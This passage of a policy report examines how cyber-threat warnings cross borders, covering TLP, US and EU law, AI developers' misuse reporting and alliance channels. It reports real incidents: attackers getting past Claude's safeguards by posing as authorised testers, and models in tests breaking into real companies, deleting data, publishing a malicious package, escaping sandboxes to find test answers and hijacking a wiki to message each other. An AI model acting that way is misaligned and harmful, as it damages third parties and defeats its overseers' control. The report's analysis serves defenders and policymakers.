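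FIRST's standard sets no fines or other penalties for recipients who ignore a label. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) describes TLP as "not legally binding" and commits the US government to following the labels on information that others share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. Leaking classified material, by contrast, can be a crime. The main consequence of breaching a TLP label is that the sender may stop sharing. A sharing group can also expel the member, and a contract can add financial penalties. Exclusion would seriously hurt a response team that depends on other teams' warnings, but it comes too late to protect a victim whose name has already leaked.

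The labels are not meant to override freedom-of-information laws either. A public hospital could receive a warning marked AMBER and later face a legal demand to release it, so the sender needs legal protection against disclosure.

### The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The US provided such protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 and easily confused with the agency CISA. The Act protects companies that share threat information under it from certain lawsuits, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws. It also limits how regulators can use the information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An antitrust exemption addresses the fear that regular exchanges between competitors will look like collusion. Two rival AI developers can therefore compare attackers' server addresses with less legal risk, but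 the Act does not allow them to fix prices or organise a boycott.

The Act's liability protection has gaps, some of which affect warnings sent abroad. A company that shares with the US government is protected from liability only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process. This protection does not expressly cover sharing with the FBI, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*. The Act also covers sharing with "non-Federal entities", which the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community summarises as state, local and tribal governments, companies and academic institutions. That summary does not mention foreign governments. A US company that writes directly to a foreign government's response team therefore cannot assume the Act protects it, and its lawyers may prefer to send the warning through a US agency.

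Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance:

- 1 October to 12 November 2025: the protections lapse for the first time.
- 31 January to 3 February 2026: they lapse again, until Congress extends the Act to 30 September.
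- September 2026: a stopgap spending bill moves the expiry date to 11 December.
- 8 December 2026: the House introduces another stopgap, which would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March 2027. Congress had not passed it that day, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This may help a company that shared during the gap, but its lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. A longer renewal has support in both parties. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

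The lapses did not make sharing illegal, and there is little evidence that they greatly reduced it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If so, AI developers that are still setting up sharing arrangements might be more affected than security companies with years of practice.

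The Act has no provisions specific to AI either. An address used in an AI-enabled attack is an ordinary indicator, and the Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating security controls, which might cover some jailbreaks. Daniel believes the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. Experts consulted by GAO were more worried. According to Bureaucracy Times, they said uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), several experts also named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges.

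### When the evidence is a chat log

A chat log contains much more personal information than a list of server addresses. Someone might have used the same account to attack a clinic and to ask about a skin rash. The log may also include stolen patient records that the attacker pasted into a prompt. Some suspicious accounts belong to security testers hired by the supposed victim, so passing on a name too early could put an innocent person under investigation in another country.

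Under the 2015 Act, a company has to remove personal information that it knows about and that is not directly related to the threat. For the clinic attack described earlier, the developer could probably keep the attacker's throwaway email address but would have to remove the question about the rash. The receptionist's address is harder to classify because it is directly related to the threat if the attacker has taken over the receptionist's account, but not if it merely appeared on a web page that the agent read.

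In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even to an IP address, if someone could reasonably link it to a person. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that using the data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Further rules apply to sending the data outside the EU. A developer can avoid many of these questions by sharing a short record of the attack, keeping the log itself and releasing it only if investigators make a lawful request, but recipients then have to trust the developer's reading of the log.

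### Rules that keep data in the country

Some countries restrict the transfer of certain data abroad or require companies to store it locally. Law professor Peter Swire, in *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows* (2026), argues that such rules slow down defenders but not attackers, who ignore them. A longer version, published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, gives the example of an attacker who tricks an employee in the EU and then moves into the same company's American systems. To follow the intruder, the security team needs account names and machine identifiers from both places. If the law keeps the European records in Europe, the team may see only part of the intruder's route.

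Swire and colleagues also modelled how long it takes to detect an attack, and found that halving the number of sensors more than doubled the average time. This shows how localisation could cause harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of any actual law, and few laws would remove half of a defender's sensors. One of the colleagues is a senior vice president at the security company CrowdStrike, which has a commercial interest in moving security data freely. Swire proposes an explicit exception for cybersecurity data, which seems reasonable for indicators. An exception for whole chat logs would be harder to justify, because most of their contents would not help a defender abroad.

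### One finding, two routes

In this invented case, a US intelligence agency has secret access to an attacker's server. At 9 a.m. on Monday, it learns that an AI agent is exploiting a flaw in clinics' booking software in several countries. The agency could issue only a secret report marked ORCON and NOFORN, and leave others to request a tearline. Or it could write an unclassified tearline at the same time and clear it for release abroad. The times below are invented, except the request delays, which follow ODNI's limits of 24 hours and seven days.

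| Recipient | Secret report first, tearline on request | Tearline written with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared analysts at other US agencies | Monday noon, in full | Monday noon, in full |
| US clinics and the AI developer | Tuesday afternoon if urgent, the following Monday if routine | Monday evening |
| Response team in Portugal | After the request and a foreign disclosure review, perhaps the following week | Monday evening |
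| Portuguese clinics | The day after their response team receives it | Tuesday |

The tearline gives the server's address, the name of the flaw and advice to install the patch, but does not explain how the agency knows. A clinic can protect itself with this information, and the AI developer can search its logs for the address and may find the attacker's account. The cleared analysts learn much more, including which clinics the attacker plans to target next, but most do not run a clinic's network.

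Even the urgent deadline of seven days may be too slow. According to figures Swire cites from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a working attack now appears on average 20 hours after someone discovers a vulnerability, compared with 23.2 days in 2025. Agencies can avoid most of the wait by writing the tearline and clearing it for foreign release before anyone asks.

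## Getting warnings out of AI companies

AI developers are the newest source of warnings about cyber incidents, and in most cases they decide whom to tell. A developer that finds an attacker's account can warn the victims, a government agency, the public, or rival developers whose models the attacker may try next. These recipients need different information. A victim wants to know what the attacker took, a rival can use the prompts and account details, and a response team abroad needs details that hospitals and companies in its country can look for in their systems.

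### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

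Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that let Claude run ordinary hacking tools. They got around its safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was doing authorised testing for a security firm. Claude then scanned networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

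During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the authorities or say when it told each victim, so outsiders cannot calculate how long victims waited for a warning. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about eight weeks after Anthropic first detected it.

Security practitioners soon complained that Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise, code samples or network captures. Without these, other organisations could not check their own logs for the group, and researchers could not verify the account. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, although it may have given the victims and authorities more detail.

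The complaint is partly right. The group had probably abandoned its servers by November, and it relied mostly on publicly available tools, whose hashes would also match tools used by legitimate security testers. But an organisation Anthropic did not know about could still have searched its September logs for an old server address. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving the addresses out, because the group already knew from the bans that Anthropic had caught it.

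### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI has reported on misuse of its models since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five state-affiliated groups that had used them. By October 2025, it had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts involved in scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks. Its case studies typically cover who the users seemed to be, what they asked for and how much the model helped them. Some also list websites or other indicators. The case studies are most useful to a response team when they give the security industry's name for a known group, because the team can then look up that group's indicators elsewhere.

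Google has a broader view than most AI developers because, besides running Gemini, it runs an email service and owns the incident response firm Mandiant. It can sometimes compare misuse of its model with malware found on victims' machines. In November 2025, its Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that security software would not recognise it. The group also described PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. It got its commands from an open-weight model hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

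For both programs, defenders can look for a script on an office computer that contacts an AI model for no obvious reason. This sign remains useful after the programs' hashes change. But Ukraine's national response team described PROMPTSTEAL under another name in July, almost four months before Google's report.

Both companies choose when to publish, often long after the events, so their reports are more useful as behavioural or strategic warnings than as tactical ones. AI developers have also issued purely strategic warnings. On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations wrote in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, according to CBS News (2026).

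### When a developer's own model breaks in

In 2026, models from several AI developers attacked organisations, which the developers then had to warn. These warnings should have been easier to give than those about the espionage campaign. The models were running in tests, so the developers had no customer's privacy to protect, and they could obtain a record of what their models had done.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

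*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside evaluator.

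In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

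It took Anthropic months to find these intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three to April. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the victims on 27 July and went public on 30 July. It had reached two of the victims, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

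The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, so no warning was possible for at least six months. The company's first search, of 141,006 test runs, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. By September, it had notified all affected parties.

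Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The victims had to change their passwords and check their data in either case, so a first warning can leave the cause open.

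#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's case, the victim detected the attack first. OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Instead of solving the exercises, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- 27 June: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. On-call staff decide that the test can continue.
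- 8 July: agents begin reaching the public internet through a flaw in a software tool.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company. The two realise that they are investigating the same incident.
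- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role.

Hugging Face learned whose models were responsible about nine days after the break-in began. The two companies made the connection through details that both held. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had been able to circulate that server name privately among AI developers, OpenAI might have recognised it sooner.

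Hugging Face warned others without knowing which model the attacker had used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledged this and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The company had also reported the incident to law enforcement. The most damaging delay came earlier, at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access a month before the June alert. A better channel to Hugging Face would not have helped while OpenAI's staff did not realise what the signs meant.

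#### Meta and Google

Anthropic's evaluator was Irregular, a security company that also tested models for Meta and Google. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during an Irregular test. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) does not give the date of the intrusion or the date the victim learned of it.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in public repositories. Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a Google executive as saying the company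 had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but Google did not say when.

| Developer | Intrusion (2026) | Developer knew | Victims knew of its role | Public knew of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | 24 July | 27 July for two victims, later for the third | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September | September |
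| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 6 August |
| Google | May | Late July | Not stated | 18 September |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Once they knew, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic took a weekend to give notice. The most effective warning between developers was OpenAI's public disclosure. It prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified the other developers, all within about ten days.

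Google said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks, which probably did little harm to the three companies if Google told them promptly. Guessing passwords and using exposed credentials are old methods, so other defenders had nothing new to block. But the silence made it harder for outsiders to judge how common such incidents were.

#### How authorities found out

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before the public heard about them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. In the US, the FBI declined to comment on the OpenAI incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July, but it could not have told them at that point that OpenAI's models were involved.

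Other governments had to rely on public sources. On 31 July, Thailand's national response team published a notice, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), relaying details about further affected services that OpenAI (2026) had added to its public post on 28 July. A three-day lag is reasonable for a public summary, but a team that depends on such posts receives only what the developer chooses to publish.

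### Private exchange between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the main voluntary channel between AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI models. A developer could use the agreement to warn the others about a new jailbreak, or about a banned group that may be moving to their models.

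Hugging Face had not signed the agreement, so the agreement could have helped in that case only if someone had brought the victim's evidence to the Forum. It also doesn't cover response teams or the developers of most open-weight models. A warning shared through the Forum can therefore lead another developer to close an account without reaching any of the organisations the attacker targeted.

Two other arrangements give defenders access to powerful models. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers do. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 others. Partners were to share lessons with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within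 90 days.

Most of the information shared through Glasswing is about vulnerabilities. A partner that finds a flaw tells whoever maintains the software, and the patch can then protect anyone who installs it, even a clinic in Portugal that has never heard of the project. But the clinic would not learn this way that an attacker is already in its network. The selection of partners also caused friction abroad. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

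OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security professionals models that refuse fewer security-related requests. Incident responders might need this, as Hugging Face found when its team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to the programme.

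Trusted access can therefore shorten the writing-up step, but only for organisations that joined before the attack. It does not oblige OpenAI to tell members about attackers it has found, or members to tell each other. Both programmes could become warning channels, since they already connect developers with vetted defenders, but they would need rules on what members must share and to whom they may pass it on.

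### Channels through the US government

In January 2025, the US agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how AI developers and companies that use AI can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. It includes checklists of what to send, such as a description of the incident, the affected systems, any indicators and the attacker's methods. CISA can then analyse the information and share it with other agencies, companies and foreign partners, within the limits set by the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label.

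Of the arrangements here, the playbook offers the clearest route from an AI developer to response teams abroad. It also fits the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing them. But it imposes no duty to report and sets no deadline for passing a warning on. It was also written mainly for incidents that affect AI systems. A developer could use the same route to report an ordinary attack on a hospital carried out with its model, but the checklists give less guidance on which prompts or account details to include.

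The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to establish a more specialised body, an AI-ISAC, whose members would share information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends an AI-ISAC with a narrower membership, connecting the leading AI developers with US national security agencies. The paper focuses mainly on attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting malicious text in its training data.

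The White House's design could get a warning to a power company or a hospital group. Banerjee and Aarne's design would let agencies give developers intelligence that the agencies could not share widely, such as signs that a foreign service was targeting a particular company, but it would run into the clearance problems described earlier. Under either design, foreign response teams would depend on a US agency or member company to pass warnings on.

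Many experts want some channel of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. They ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among possible AI security priorities, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which helped design the study and write the paper, discloses that it could benefit financially from some of the recommendations. Information sharing is not obviously one of them, although the 2026 incidents gave Irregular direct experience of the problem.

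### What the law requires

Some incidents are no longer a matter of choice. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents:

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | As under the AI Act |
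| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's involvement, so they would not have shortened the months in which Anthropic did not know that Claude had attacked anyone. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

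#### Which incidents count

California's definition leaves out most of the incidents in this section. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, but only if death or bodily injury follows. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

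The 2025 espionage campaign would probably not have been reportable under California's law, since nobody stole Claude and there were no known injuries. Claude's intrusions during tests probably would not be either. The incident in which OpenAI's agents got around its network controls might be reportable, depending on whether the agents' actions count as deceiving the company. A developer could therefore comply with the law without ever reporting a model that had helped spies break into several organisations.

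The AI Act is broader, but its reporting deadline, "without undue delay," is vague. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the takeover stayed secret for weeks. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, the public cannot tell whether the rule led to a prompt report.

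#### Where the reports go

None of these laws requires the recipient of a report to send a usable warning to response teams. California's authorities may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A federal agency could then pass some of it to another country, but the state law sets no deadline for this. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the copies that legislators receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents, which may help lawmakers see a trend but will come too late to help block an attack.

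The EU's AI Office could in principle alert the national response teams. But its main job is to supervise AI developers, and incident reports mostly serve that purpose. They explain what went wrong and what the developer will change. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. A team of that size could forward indicators quickly if developers supplied them separately from their incident reports, but it would struggle to turn long reports into warnings for every affected sector.

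### Reasons to stay quiet

Concern for its reputation can discourage a company from disclosing an incident or encourage it to do so. OpenAI's disclosure brought it weeks of critical coverage and demands for more detail, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena as part of an investigation. Other states' attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios. A company that sees this has a reason to say as little as possible. But Google's silence led to headlines such as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet for months* (2026). A developer can also gain from publicity, because an account of a dangerous attack advertises how capable its model is, so readers have reason to be wary of dramatic claims without evidence they can check.

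Customer privacy is a better reason for caution when the attacker used an ordinary account. A company that hands over chat logs too readily could lose the trust of customers who have done nothing wrong, including legitimate security testers. Customer privacy does not explain the delays in the 2026 test incidents, because those logs contained no customer conversations. Anthropic withheld most transcripts from the public to protect the victims, but this did not prevent it from telling the victims.

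Developers also have to consider how a government might use their reports. The AI Office receives incident reports and enforces the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has also reserved the right to interview a company's staff during investigations, according to Fortune. If the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny, others may report only what the law clearly requires. But the Commission can hardly promise to ignore what it learns, and some members of the European Parliament already think it relies too heavily on companies to report on themselves.

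Anthropic has a further difficulty in the US. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The government had argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a report about a model's misbehaviour would be used as evidence in such a dispute. There is no public sign that it has withheld a warning for this reason, and the Pentagon does not run the AI playbook. The risk would be greater under an AI-ISAC that connected developers directly with national security agencies.

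Governments could reduce this conflict by limiting how regulators use information that companies volunteer, as the 2015 US Act does for threat indicators. Developers could also split their reports in two. On the first day, they could send the victims and a response team a short technical record with the server addresses, the dates and the flaw the attacker used. They could explain why the safeguards failed in a later report to the regulator, once their lawyers and engineers have finished it.

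## Sharing through intelligence and military alliances

Governments exchange their most sensitive warnings inside alliances whose members have agreed in advance who may read which material. An agency that finds an attacker's server can send its allies the secret report and the evidence without waiting for a tearline, a version with the sensitive details removed. This can get the warning to allied agencies days sooner, but it helps much less when the target is a clinic, which has no staff cleared to read the report.

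In a hypothetical example, a British agency learns at 9 a.m. that an AI agent is breaking into clinics through their booking software. It marks its report for release to the Five Eyes and posts it on their shared classified network. An Australian analyst reads the report within the hour, including how the British found out, and searches Australian data for the same server. The Canadians add a second address. By evening the five agencies know more than any of them could have found alone. Portugal has not yet received any of this because it belongs to NATO but not to the Five Eyes. Under originator control, the British and the Canadians must both agree before anyone shows the Portuguese the combined result.

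### The Five Eyes and their cyber agencies

The Five Eyes grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. In March 1946 the two countries signed a secret agreement, later called UKUSA, to exchange intercepted communications and their analysis of them. They shared by default, and either country had to ask for an exception to withhold something. Each also had to seek the other's agreement before dealing with a third country on communications intelligence. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade.

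Cyber agencies provide a newer and more public channel for sharing. They advise companies, take reports from victims and publish warnings. Most of them are still part of a signals intelligence service, which lets them draw on intercepted communications. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, belongs to GCHQ, and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand are also part of such services. The US has two cyber agencies, the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and the civilian agency CISA.

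The agencies do not publish their drafting rules for joint advisories, but the finished documents suggest roughly how they are written. One agency leads, usually the one with the best evidence. Its partners compare the draft with their own cases, add indicators or TTPs, and object to wording they cannot support. Each agency then clears the text in its own country, and they all publish on the same day. A hospital in New Zealand has more reason to trust a US agency's finding if its own government has signed it. However, publication has to wait until the slowest agency has cleared the text.

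In July 2024, for example, Australia's cyber agency led an advisory on APT40, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan and South Korea co-signed it. The two intrusions it described dated from 2022, and it is unclear how much of the delay was spent on drafting. The group's methods were still worth looking for when the advisory came out, but blocking server addresses from 2022 would have stopped very little.

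### The statement of 22 June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of all six agencies issued a joint statement on AI. The signatories of Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for the UK, and David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of CISA for the US. They expected advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked the leaders of organisations to do five things:

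1. Cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside, and isolate systems that do not need them.
2. Install patches faster, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Test response plans on the assumption that a breach will happen.

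The Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new. They also want defenders to use AI themselves, for instance to find flaws earlier and watch for unusual behaviour.

This is a strategic warning and does not identify any attacker, flaw or server. The agencies published it, so a hospital board in Portugal could read it at the same time as one in Britain.

The forecast was, if anything, late, because by 22 June Claude and Gemini models had already broken into real companies during tests. Their developers did not yet know this, and nothing in the statement suggests that the agencies did. An alliance built on intercepting communications has no special insight into what happens inside an AI developer's test environment. The signatories call their partnership "deep and transparent", but they publish no figures on how quickly they share warnings.

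### NATO's cyber bodies

NATO has 32 members and few cyber forces of its own. Almost all the capability belongs to national services, which make it available when NATO asks and they agree, according to Crowther (2026), in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. NATO defends its own networks, and each ally defends the rest. The alliance's main bodies and tools for this work need consent from different people:

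| Body or tool | What it does | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, due by 2028 | Will build on the existing centre in Mons, Belgium, that protects NATO's networks | NATO, for its own networks |
| Malware Information Sharing Platform | Lets allies exchange technical details of malware | The ally that supplies the data |
| Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability | Matches an ally under attack with allies that can help | The ally that asks and each ally that offers |
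| Rapid reaction teams | Assist an ally | The North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus |

NATO allies announced the new centre at their 2024 summit in Washington. The Record reported that NATO modelled it on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where civilian specialists work alongside industry and the military. If the design works, an analyst from a security company could tell a military officer about a new attack in person, though the company would still decide what the analyst may share.

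The malware platform deals most directly with ordinary warnings. Belgium took the lead on it in November 2013. Its main attraction, according to NATO's *Sharing malware information to defeat cyber attacks* (2013), is that allies can exchange the technical characteristics of malware without giving details of the attack. A defence ministry can upload a file's hash and the address of the server it contacted without admitting to a break-in. Before the platform existed, every ally was analysing the same malware separately, NATO's Ian West told Defence and Security, much as scientists had done with the WANK worm in 1989. Outside the alliance, the response team for the EU's institutions can use the platform's unclassified material under an arrangement signed in February 2016, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

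After an attack, an ally can request help through the incident support capability, and NATO connects it with counterparts that offer malware analysis, threat intelligence or digital forensics. NATO describes the capability as a voluntary clearing house that uses national assets. Representatives of 20 allied agencies practised using it in April 2025. Its value to other potential victims depends on whether the ally that analyses the malware uploads the results to the platform, which it can do only if the victim agrees.

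An ally can therefore send the other 31 a server address without needing them all to approve first. The need for consensus slows collective acts, such as sending a team, but warnings are more often held up because the one ally that has the evidence has chosen not to share it.

### What NATO has decided on AI and cyber defence

Most of NATO's recent decisions concern money and tools. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, allies agreed to count up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year towards purposes that include defending networks, according to the declaration NATO published. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026), dated 8 July 2026, mentions cyber assets once and says that allies are "adopting powerful AI models". Neither this declaration nor NATO's list of key announcements (2026) mentions sharing threat data.

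According to Crowther, allies updated their Cyber Defence Pledge in 2026 to require standardised incident reports within 24 hours and made real-time sharing of threat intelligence a policy objective. A binding 24-hour limit would be a large change for an alliance that relies on voluntary sharing, and NATO's published summit texts do not confirm it. The limit may be in an unpublished document, since The Record reports that the goals of the 2023 pledge are classified. Even so, requiring reports to NATO within 24 hours would not shorten the time needed to clear a version for hospitals.

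In March 2026, NATO allies met Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea in Prague and agreed on more exchanges between experts. They also discussed using AI to detect threats faster, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO, Indo-Pacific partners pledge deeper cyber defence ties in Prague* (2026). In May, NATO signed non-commercial agreements with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET. The Next Web's *NATO just formalised cybersecurity partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, and ESET* (2026) lists threat intelligence among the subjects they cover. These companies run security software on large numbers of machines outside the military, so they can see attacks that NATO's own sensors would miss.

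*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave NATO this access in November, and that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. Like the company's Trusted Access programme, this access can speed up analysis but does not in itself commit OpenAI to pass on warnings of misuse. Such a commitment would probably be worth more to the allies than faster analysis.

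NATO official Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe says the alliance's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, according to DiMolfetta and Konkel's *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (2026). He also says AI could cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation to hours or even minutes, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). At a conference in November, he called for allies to exercise information sharing "realistically", among other things, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026).

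### Why most data stays national

One practical reason is that national agencies, companies and victims collect the data under national laws, and NATO has no power to demand it. Allies keep control even when they share networks. In Federated Mission Networking, NATO sets technical and security standards and each ally connects its own equipment, so an American unit can communicate with a Portuguese one without either country handing over its network.

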